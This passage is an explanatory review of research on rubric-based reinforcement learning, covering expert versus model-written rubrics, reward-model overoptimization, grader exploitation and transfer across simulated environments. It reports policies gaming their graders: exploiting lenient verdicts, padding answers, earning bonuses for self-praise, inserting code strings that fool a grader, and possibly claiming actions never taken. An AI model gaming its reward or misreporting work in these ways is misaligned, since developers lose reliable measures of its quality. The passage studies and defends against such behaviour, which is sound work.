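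A smaller experiment produced a smaller gain. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained another 4-billion-parameter model on expert criteria for about 320 AdvancedIF prompts, and its score on 81 other prompts rose from 75.6% to 79.5%. They saved ten versions of the model during training and reported the one that scored highest on those same 81 prompts, which makes the gain look larger than it would on new prompts.

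The strongest figure in favour of expert authors comes from RubricBench, which tests whether a rubric gives the higher score to whichever of two answers people preferred. Mehta and colleagues cite a gap there of about 27 percentage points between human-written and model-written rubrics applied by the same grader. Rubricon's rubrics favoured the preferred answer in only 59.8% of the pairs where the two scores clearly differed. RubricBench deliberately uses difficult pairs, and choosing between two finished answers differs from training a policy. Still, the result suggests that the near tie at Scale AI may not hold on harder material.

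### Making a little expert time go further

Several teams have tried to use much less expert work than a full rubric for every task requires. At the investment company Vanguard, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) used about 100 expert judgments in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. "Dense" here means the reward has many possible values.

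The model being trained, Qwen3-1.7B, rewrites a user's question as a search query. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria: keep the meaning, keep names and other key details, be specific, and write a clean query. They checked that a grading model using these criteria ranked queries as the experts had, then used it to score the trained model's rewrites of about 79,000 questions.

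Without any rewriting, one of the first three search results contained the answer 71.9% of the time. A policy trained with a graded reward based only on search results did no better. Adding the expert criteria to the reward raised the figure to between 73.6% and 74.0%, depending on their weight. The paper's headline gain of 6% is measured against a weaker baseline, a pass-or-fail reward that reduced the figure to 68.0%.

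The criteria clearly helped, but the experts may not have been necessary. A language model could easily have proposed the same four criteria, and the study did not compare the experts' criteria with model-written ones. The team also tested the policy on general-knowledge questions, where financial expertise hardly matters.

A single list suits this job because every rewrite has the same purpose. It works less well for varied tasks. Gunjal and colleagues found that one general list for all their medical prompts did worse than a rubric for each prompt. *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) found something similar for models that operate websites. After training on pairs of better and worse attempts, a policy completed 19.1% of tasks when the attempts were ranked with a generic list, 22.4% with a list for that kind of work, and 25.2% with criteria that a model wrote from the task description. Also discarding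 attempts that were weak on any one criterion raised the last figure to 27.8%. Ding did not test expert-written criteria.

Experts' existing work can also replace new judgments. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) starts from published papers, prize-winning fiction and Wikipedia articles. It trains a model to write criteria that score this human writing above the policy's current writing, then trains the policy on those criteria, and repeats until the criteria no longer score the human writing higher. The method improved writing in all three areas, but the features that separate human writing from a model's don't always make it good. The paper says its criteria may be biased towards the model they were trained against and don't fully capture expert quality.

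A person can also correct criteria that a model has written. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains models to use tools safely, compares human-revised rubrics with versions from three models on 200 training tasks. The human revisions were generally stricter, mostly because they tightened criteria that were vague or too easy to meet. Scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from scores from the human-revised rubrics by 0.11 on average, about as much as GPT-5.1's rubrics varied when it wrote them five times (0.12). The human corrections could still have mattered a great deal on a few tasks without changing the average much.

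*Writer-R1* (2026) reports that, for creative writing, criteria written by a small model worked as well as human-curated ones or slightly better. In the comparison, three writing models used the criteria to revise their drafts. This result may not carry over to training, because reinforcement learning gives a policy thousands of opportunities to exploit a bad criterion, while a model making one revision has little opportunity to do so.

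### Cost and ageing

There is a strong practical case against expert-written rubrics, even if they are better. The model-written rubrics for Scale AI's larger medical set contain about 155,000 criteria. At HealthBench's rate of criteria per physician, writing that many would have taken more than 800 physicians.

Automatic methods are cheap by comparison, even with careful checking. Rubricon's first stage needs about 2,500 verdicts per task (five rubrics with around 20 criteria each, eight sample answers and three checks). Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $12 for roughly 95,000 verdicts during training, and at that price the stage would cost around 30 cents. The later stages add to this, but the total is still far below the $200 or more that developers usually pay for a task.

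Rubrics also become outdated. As a model improves, it meets more of the criteria in every attempt, so the developer needs harder ones. A developer who relies on experts has to hire them again, while software can generate new criteria overnight from the latest models' answers.

This method works best for developers who are catching up, because a small developer can compare its policy with a much better model and turn the differences into criteria. The developer of the best model has no stronger one to compare it with, so it can use the method to describe what its model already does well but is less able to identify what the model should do next. Tkachenko and colleagues tested rubrics from GPT-5.1 on answers from somewhat newer models, but they say it is unclear whether the rubrics will keep working as models improve further.

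Experts don't always write good criteria either. Tkachenko and colleagues left the chemistry tasks out of one benchmark because the expert rubrics were vague in places and inconsistent about numerical precision. They still recommend that experts always review and improve generated rubrics, and say this takes far less time than writing them from scratch. They didn't measure the time saved, or train a model on the reviewed rubrics to see how much the review helped.

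## Experiments on the grader's mistakes

A language model usually grades answers against the rubric, whether an expert or a model wrote it. The policy makes many thousands of attempts and learns from the grader's verdicts, so it has many chances to find answers that the grader wrongly accepts. To study this, researchers train a policy on one grader's scores and have a better grader score the same answers. If only the training grader's score rises, the policy is learning to exploit that grader's mistakes.

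### Over-optimising a reward model

The classic version of this experiment used reward models and predates rubric training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed more comparisons than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then trained a policy to raise a small model's score and recorded the gold model's score during training.

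The gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score roughly followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in gold score, and d is how far the policy has moved from its starting point, calculated as the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The constant α reflects the early gains, and β reflects the strength of the later decline. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5 and falls to zero when d is 12.2. If β is 0.3 instead, the gain peaks at 3.1 when d is 10.3. In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower β and about the same α.

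Simple random error can't produce this fall. Suppose the small model's score were true quality plus unrelated, normally distributed noise with a third of the variance of true quality. A quarter of each gain in score would then come from noise, but true quality would keep rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that some other kind of error must be involved. The systematic errors described earlier, which a policy can learn to produce, are an obvious candidate.

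In these experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point helped no more than stopping training early. A policy five times larger reached its best performance at almost the same distance from its starting point and exploited the small reward model about as much. Training the reward model on more comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 it was hardly better than guessing.

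Later work extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their simplified model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

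$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers in the data that are relevant to a given question. Once K passes the logarithm, more training against the reward model can't help. More data raises the limit very slowly. If p is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it by 11%. The predicted square-root-of-log pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their tests, but these selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not include reinforcement learning.

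### A weak grader and a strong one

A general-purpose language model that follows written criteria might be harder to exploit than a reward model trained on a limited set of comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this at Scale AI in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. For each subject, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model, keeping all other settings the same.

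A reference panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers with the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training. The table compares the two graders' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained policy.

| Grader | Subject | Agrees with panel | Accepts what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel accepts |
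|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

These figures are shares of all verdicts. In a sample of medical answers from the untrained policy, the panel accepted about 29% of the criteria by weight. At that rate, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepts about 15% of unmet criteria and wrongly rejects about 23% of met ones, which gives a J of roughly 0.6. If these errors were random, they would only slow learning, according to the theory of Rad and colleagues.

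### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

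Here is an invented example for one question about a child's fever.

| Criterion | Weight | Credited at step 100 | Credited at step 125 | Panel models that accept it at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the child's age | 5 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| States the temperature at which to call a doctor | 4 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Says to give fluids and explains why | 3 | No | Yes | 1 |
| Lists three warning signs | 3 | No | Yes | 3 |
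| Gives the correct dose of paracetamol | 2 | No | No | 0 |

The three new credits have a total weight of 10. The whole panel rejects only the credit for temperature, so the exploitation rate is 4/10, or 40%. Under a majority vote, the credit for fluids would also count as wrong, and the rate would be 70%. The researchers chose the stricter definition to avoid overstating the problem, and calculated the rate over 300 test questions per subject.

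With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader similarly to the original policy, with rates that started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

These rates cover only credits the policy has just gained. By the end, 65% of the new medical credits were wrong, a much higher share than among all the policy's medical credits. A criterion that the policy meets in some attempts and misses in others also counts as new each time it comes back. As real improvement runs out, these borderline cases make up more of the new credit, so the rate can rise even if the policy has found no new way to mislead the grader. The rates stayed flat under the strong grader, which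 suggests that this is only part of the explanation.

By overall score, however, training with the weak grader still did more good than harm in the medical run. The panel's score for the policy rose from 25% to 38% and ended at 36%. Scores on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, followed the same pattern, rising from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200 and then slipping to 27.7% by step 450. The paper says that the policy lost 25% of its gain, but these scores give 19%. With the strong grader, the score peaked at 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

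### Three kinds of grading error

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit and every panel member disagreed with it. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining why each mistake happened, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into types. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to leave out the subject matter, so the examples below are invented.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
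| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the dose and how often to take it. The answer gives only the dose. |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning not to drive. The answer says that the drug causes drowsiness. |
| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a recommendation to test iron levels. The answer discusses anaemia in general. |

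The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also hardly changed between subjects or during training. They may have been so similar partly because a single model described every case.

Most errors of the first type involved a criterion that joined two requirements. The grading instructions already required both graders to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, so clearer instructions may not help much. Rubric authors could instead split the dose and frequency into separate criteria, though this would make the rubric longer.

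### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

A panel of three expensive models is too costly for many developers, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs only the policy. They give the policy a question together with its rubric and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how probable those answers are under the policy with the rubric in the prompt, and how probable they are with the question alone. The difference is what they call the self-internalization gap:

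$$\Delta = \overline{\log p(\text{token}\mid\text{question})} - \overline{\log p(\text{token}\mid\text{question, rubric})}$$

The bars denote averages over all tokens. If the average log-probability is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, Δ is −0.4. Δ approaches 0 as the policy learns to answer the same way without the rubric as it would have with it.

Within each run, Δ closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best value always came within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak grader's own score was highest at or near the end of training, so it gave no sign that training should stop earlier. In the medical runs with that grader, across three policy sizes, stopping at the best value of Δ would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 points below its peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping where the grader's score was highest.

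Δ also moves closer to 0 when a policy follows a bad rubric more closely, so Δ can't be used to detect faults in the rubric. In the experiment, when the untrained policy could see the medical rubrics, the panel gave it 75%. Without them, the policy trained with the weak grader never scored above 38%. A large part of the score seems to depend on guessing what the rubric's author will look for.

### Higher scores for worse answers

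A grader that applies every criterion correctly can still reward bad answers if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original policy with the one they had trained on medical questions using the strong grader. The three panel models judged both policies' answers to 500 questions, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

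The judges without the rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that asked for something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was on criteria that asked for the absence of errors or other faults. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but not every false or irrelevant thing it might say. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it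 met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Answers that met more of the presence criteria also tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was not higher, so the policy probably made more mistakes mainly because it said more. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not train a policy on reweighted rubrics to see whether the problem went away.

Overall quality fell in all four runs, but it fell more with the weak grader. In medicine the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points.

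### How far these results hold

The panel is itself made of models, and the evidence that it is a better judge is weaker than it looks. On about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject, the panel's members had a macro-F1 of 0.79 to 0.81. GPT-4o-mini scored slightly lower, at 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.80 in both, which is within the panel's range, so there is little reason to assume that the panel is right when it rejects something GPT-OSS-120B accepted. The strong grader's exploitation rates of 15% to 28% may therefore include many of the panel's mistakes.

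*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a set of tasks that can't honestly be completed as asked, shows how much such rates depend on the set-up used to decide whether an answer deserved its score. For one model's 45 rubrics, the researchers kept the answers and the grader's scores fixed, changed only this set-up, and measured exploitation rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%.

The judges without a rubric had instructions that counted against long answers. Conciseness was one of the qualities they rated. They scored factual correctness by the number of false claims, so a long answer could lose marks even if it was just as reliable per sentence as a short one. The prompt also said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is reasonable, but a physician might value completeness more.

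The result may not apply to expert rubrics that penalise faults. Models wrote the RubricHub rubrics, and every criterion had a positive weight. Physicians gave many HealthBench criteria negative points, and the effect was much weaker when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on that benchmark. Judges using the physicians' criteria preferred the trained policy on 68% of the questions with a clear winner, while judges without them preferred the original on 57%. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. However, the policy had trained on RubricHub, and the study didn't test one that loses points for faults throughout training, which might do better still.

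Each configuration also had only one training run. Other experiments make the basic finding, that policies exploit weak graders, more secure:

- Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, also at Scale AI, trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check it. On the hardest HealthBench questions, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A judge that was merely stricter would give lower scores throughout and would not show a fall.
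- Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a team led from Tsinghua University, added a known fault to the grader, so they needed no panel to identify it. It paid a large bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. With a bonus for self-praise, its HealthBench score was 36.1%, compared with 47.4% after ordinary training and 42.8% before any training. In the two other settings, the rewarded feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover.
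- *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks whose rules can be written as code, so that a program could give the exact score for every attempt. Training on one deliberately lenient checker lowered the true score in every repeated run, compared with training on the exact one, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them.

Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. This makes it more likely that the policies in *Rubrics as Rewards* exploited the grader too. Their gains are unlikely to be entirely false, though, since Mahmoud and colleagues' policy also improved on HealthBench under a different grader.

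### Better graders and changing rubrics

A stronger grader is the simplest remedy. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, it added about four points to the final HealthBench score and more than halved the decline in overall quality, but it couldn't correct for what the rubrics left out. It also costs more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is at least 20 times as expensive per token as GPT-4o-mini, and the grader has to judge every attempt in a training run.

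Developers sometimes block a specific trick, but they can do so only after someone has noticed it. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for models that act as assistants, describes a policy that learned to put strings of increasingly complicated code into its actions, which led the grader to pass them. An extra style check stopped this.

Rubric Dropout is a more general method. At each training step, the software ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria so that no shortcut is rewarded every time. Within a step, it ignores the same criteria for every attempt at a question. The table shows the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

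| | Peak without dropout | Average late in training, without dropout | Average late in training, half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and stopping training at the peak would have worked better. A developer with only the cheap grader can't tell where the peak is, though a signal such as Δ might help find it.

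Another approach is to add criteria as new faults appear. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, started with rubrics written by people, including experts in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. At each step, their software pairs new attempts with answers from an earlier version of the policy. Another model, o3-mini, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. The software removes duplicates and adds about eight new criteria before it calculates the rewards.

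One of their examples is the question of how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers include this, but one adds an irrelevant remark about acid and the other adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The original rubric gives both answers the same score, but comparing them can produce criteria that separate them.

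The method beat fixed rubrics by up to 8% on a mixture of public tests and the team's own questions. This shows that even expert rubrics leave out things worth rewarding, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from less reward hacking. Comparing two answers also can't reveal a fault they share. *EvoRubrics* (2026) counts 40 calls to outside models per training step for this method, modestly more than the 32 for a fixed rubric. Its own method, which trains a rubric writer alongside the policy, needs about 80.

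### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers can also look for a grader's weaknesses before the policy finds them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes one method, RubricArmor. A model drafts a rubric, and an attacker model writes an answer meant to pass every criterion but still fail the user. If the question is about the capital of France and the rubric checks only for "Paris", the attacker might write that Paris is the capital and lies in Asia.

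If the grader then gives this answer full marks, a separate judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and serious. If so, another model revises the rubric. The software keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs up to seven times and ends early after three rounds without a change. Because each attack has to get full marks from the actual grader, it can expose wording that the grader misreads as well as missing criteria.

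On nine sets of answer pairs with a known better answer, the initial rubrics scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time and the revised rubrics 77.1%. The best competing method reached 74.0%. Most of the gain depended on the attacker writing out the bad answers, because the revised rubrics reached only 71.7% when it just described possible faults. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

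The gains in training were smaller. The researchers trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 everyday requests, then tested them on hard HealthBench questions. Average scores were 2.0 to 3.3 points higher than the untrained policies' and 0.6 to 1.4 points higher than the best competing method's. Communication scores rose for all three, so these policies don't seem to have become bloated the way Mahmoud and colleagues' policy did.

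The paper calls this indirect evidence against reward hacking. It compares finished policies and doesn't track the training grader's score alongside a stronger judge's during training, so it can't show whether the usual divergence between them shrank or was only delayed. The same model also serves as attacker, judge and reviewer, so it can only repair faults it recognises. A wrong drug dose that it judges plausible would survive all seven rounds. The study includes no expert-written rubrics for comparison.

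Revisions can also make answers worse, even when the new criterion sounds sensible. In *Rubrics on Trial*, much the same team (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and asked two models which version was better. The models chose correctly between 15% and 72% of the time when they read the rubrics, depending on the model and the benchmark, and between 65% and 91% of the time when they compared answers written to fit each version.

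## Experiments on whether training in environments transfers

Most of the experiments so far tested a model on questions much like those it had trained on. Developers who buy environments hope for more, because they can't simulate every office where the model might be used. They need practice in a simulated refunds department to make the model better at jobs that nobody has simulated. Researchers call this transfer, and some kinds are much harder to achieve than others.

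### Three kinds of transfer

Suppose a developer has trained a policy in the simulated shop that sold the cracked kettle. The easiest test of transfer is a new task in the same environment, such as a complaint about a late parcel, with the same tools, database and refund rules. A harder test is a task in a new environment with different tools and rules, such as an airline's booking system.

The developer can also keep the shop and the complaint but change the harness, the software that connects the policy to them. The harness supplies standing instructions, names the tools, formats their results and cuts material from the conversation when it gets too long. A policy that learned to refund customers with a tool called `issue_refund` may do worse if the tool is renamed.

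Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, propose a way to decide whether two environments E and E′ really differ. They compare what a policy would experience in each:

$$d(E,E') = \sup_{\pi}\; D\big(P(z_{1:H}\mid \pi,E),\; P(z_{1:H}\mid \pi,E')\big)$$

Here z₁:H is the record of the first H steps (observations, actions and rewards), and D measures the difference between two probability distributions. The supremum, sup, gives the largest difference across the test policies π. If d is 0, every test policy produces the same distribution of records in both environments, so they are effectively the same environment. Most researchers only count environments, so "1,000 environments" can mean a lot of variety or very little.

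A new harness also counts as a new environment by this measure, since it changes what the policy sees and can do. It still deserves a separate test because the tasks stay the same, so a lower score shows that the policy had learned habits suited to the original harness.

### Corecraft, a simulated customer-support department

In February 2026, Surge AI, the seller of expert labour behind *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, published a detailed test of an expert-built environment in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026). The environment represents the customer-support department of an invented online shop for computer parts. It contains more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including orders, warranties and rules about which parts fit together, and 23 tools for reading and changing them. Domain experts wrote the tasks and rubrics.

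The records are deliberately untidy, with gaps and conflicting timestamps. One search tool returns at most ten results, with no indication when there are more. One task required finding all the November orders for a product. GPT-5.2 got exactly ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list.

The researchers split the tasks at random into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing. They trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, for one pass through the training tasks, using GRPO with 16 attempts per task. A language model compared each final response with the rubric, and the reward was the share of criteria met. The Corecraft test, however, counted a task as passed only if the response met every criterion.

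The researchers also tested the policy on benchmarks outside Corecraft. τ²-Bench is the successor to *τ-bench*, and its retail section covers customer service for a different shop. Toolathlon has 108 long tasks, such as marking students' assignments or managing a company's servers, across 32 applications. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, checks whether a model calls the right tools with the right inputs. "Parallel" means several calls in one turn.

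| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Corecraft tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% | 11.4 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 |
| BFCL, parallel calls | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| BFCL, simple calls | 91.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 |

The largest gain is on the easiest kind of transfer, to held-out tasks set in the same simulated company as the training tasks. The policy had already been trained on that company's tools, product range and warranty rules. Mehta and colleagues give no error bars. If each policy had attempted each of the 150 tasks once, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 1 to 22 points. The actual interval is probably narrower, because neither score is a whole number of tasks out of 150, which suggests the team averaged several attempts.

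Toolathlon provides the best evidence of transfer to new environments, because its tasks are so different from customer support. The researchers ran the whole test three times. After training, the number of tasks that the policy solved at least once rose from 32 to 38, and the number it solved every time rose from 10 to 19. Training therefore seems to have improved the policy's reliability more than the range of tasks it can solve. Toolathlon also checks results by executing code, so the policy can't have gained points by learning to produce answers that a language-model grader scores highly. However, all the results come from a single training run, and repeating the test doesn't show how much a second training run would have differed.

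### What caused the Corecraft gains

The researchers compared the trained policy's attempts with the untrained model's on the same tasks to find out what the policy had learned. In one task, the model had to find orders with a certain status that a customer placed after opening a support ticket, within a 30-day window. The untrained model found the orders but compared the dates inconsistently. The trained policy compared them explicitly, removed orders from before the ticket and applied the 30-day limit.

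Mehta and colleagues argue that habits like this one are useful far beyond computer parts and help explain the gains on other tests. They credit realistic workflows, varied tasks and expert-written rubrics with teaching such habits. The argument is plausible, but this example is weak evidence for the role of expert-written rubrics, because a simple program could generate thousands of orders with random dates, generate tasks that require finding the orders within a date range, and check the answers exactly.

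If shared habits explain the transfer, the gains on Toolathlon should be largest for tasks that resemble Corecraft's. The paper says they are, but its breakdown by category gives scores only for the trained model, such as 37.8% for data analysis and finance, 30.3% for online shops and 8.3% for the note-taking program Notion. Without scores for the untrained model, GLM 4.6, a reader can't tell whether training helped with data analysis or the model was already good at it.

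Another possible explanation is that the policy mainly learned to keep working and check its results, which almost any long practice with tools might teach. This would fit the rise in its average number of turns per Toolathlon task, from 27.9 before training to 33.2 after.

Another weakness is that the grader reads only the final response, so a policy could get credit for saying it processed a return when the database shows that it didn't. The researchers argue that narrow, factual criteria make the grader reliable, but they report no comparison with human graders. These problems cast more doubt on the held-out score than on the outside tests, which use their own graders.

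The biggest gap is that Surge AI didn't train the same model on a cheaper environment for comparison. The company sells environments like the one it tested and benefits if buyers believe that quality matters. The paper leaves comparisons with synthetic tasks, simpler rubrics and fewer records to future work. Its results are good evidence that practice in one realistic environment can help in others, but they can't show that expert authorship was the reason.

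### Agent-World, with environments built by software

Two months later, *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reported transfer from environments that no expert had written. The team, from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, used language models for nearly all the work. An agent starts with a theme, often the description of a real online service, and searches the web for data to turn into a database. A coding agent then writes tools for the database and tests for each tool. This process produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

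The software makes some tasks by chaining tool calls that depend on one another, such as creating an order and then looking up its details. It runs the chain to get the correct answer, and a model writes a request that would require those steps but doesn't name the tools. Other tasks start from a program that solves them, and a second program checks the policy's answer. The quality checks are lenient. A tool can stay if it passes just over half its tests, and a task can stay if an agent reaches a consistent answer in two of five tries, although a consistent answer can be wrong.

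The researchers varied the number of environments from none to all 1,978 and averaged the scores on four tests. For Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, steeply up to 500 environments and more slowly after that.

The environments probably don't account for the whole rise. The 18.4% matches the average score of Qwen3-8B with no extra training. Before reinforcement learning, the finished policy learned to copy 40,000 attempts by a stronger ByteDance model, and the paper doesn't report results for a policy with only this stage. About half the rise comes from one test, web search, where the score went from 7.0% to 47.0%. The paper also doesn't report whether policies trained in more environments also trained on more tasks in total, which could have helped them even without the extra variety.

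It is tempting to compare Agent-World's gains with Corecraft's, since both teams used τ²-Bench Retail.

| | Corecraft | Agent-World |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 1, with expert-written tasks | 1,978, built by language models |
| Policy | GLM 4.6, 357 billion parameters | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion parameters |
| Copying stage before reinforcement learning | None reported | 40,000 attempts by a stronger model |
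| Tasks for reinforcement learning | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| τ²-Bench Retail, before and after | 68.7% to 76.1% | 34.0% to 72.8% |

Agent-World's gain is five times as large, but its policy started at half the score and had more basic mistakes to correct. The two studies also differ in nearly everything else, so comparing them can't show which kind of environment is better. Agent-World does show that a policy can improve a great deal on unfamiliar tests without expert-written tasks. *SynthTools* (2025) goes further and has a language model simulate the tools by inventing their replies. Qwen3 models trained on attempts recorded with these simulated tools improved on several tests, including some that use real online services.

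### The number of environments and the mix

Comparisons between projects suggest that the number of environments is a poor guide to the results, as one would expect if variety matters. *EnvFactory* (2026) used only 85 environments and reports improvements of up to 15% on an earlier version of BFCL. *Agent World Model* (2026) offers 1,000 synthetic environments and reports that policies trained on them generalise to unfamiliar ones. But when Dong and colleagues tested its 8-billion-parameter policy on BFCL, it scored 40.0%, no better than the untrained Qwen3-8B, which scored 40.4%.

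Such comparisons depend heavily on who runs the test. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, Dong and colleagues measured 34.9% for that policy, slightly below the untrained model's 35.4%. A later study lists 45.0%, a figure it took from the policy's developers, which would be a gain of almost ten points over the untrained model.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, provide better evidence because they held total compute constant. They collected 200 games and puzzles that a policy plays from images. As they added environments to the training mixture, performance fluctuated rather than rising steadily.

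They then designed a way to choose a smaller set. GPT-5 read 40 attempts in each environment and listed the abilities involved, such as identifying a target's position. The software builds the set one environment at a time, always adding the one with the highest value of

$$\text{gain} = \lambda_1\,(\text{new abilities}) - \lambda_2\,(\text{overlap}) - \lambda_3\,(\text{conflict})$$

where the λs are weights that the researchers choose. Overlap is the similarity to the most similar environment already in the set. Conflict depends on the gradient g, the direction in which training on an environment would move the policy's weights. For two environments, it is

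$$\max\big(0,\,-\cos(g_1,g_2)\big)$$

and the software uses the highest value for any environment in the set. If two environments pull the weights in similar directions, the cosine is positive and the conflict is 0. If the cosine is −0.4, the conflict is 0.4.

The method covered all 72 core abilities with 30 environments. The table shows scores in environments that none of the policies had trained on. Each cell gives the score on single-turn tasks, then on multi-turn tasks.

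| Training environments | 4-billion-parameter policy | 8-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 / 9.5 | 16.3 / 11.2 |
| All 200 | 17.6 / 8.3 | 19.6 / 12.5 |
| 30, sampled evenly from existing categories | 17.9 / 7.1 | 20.8 / 9.5 |
| 30, chosen by the method | 21.0 / 12.2 | 23.2 / 17.0 |

Training on all 200 environments made the smaller policy slightly worse at multi-turn tasks. Choosing 30 at random within each category didn't help either, so the advantage comes from which environments the method chose, not from using fewer. The term for avoiding conflict mattered most. Without it, the method chose 34 environments and the smaller policy's scores fell to 18.5 and 6.8.

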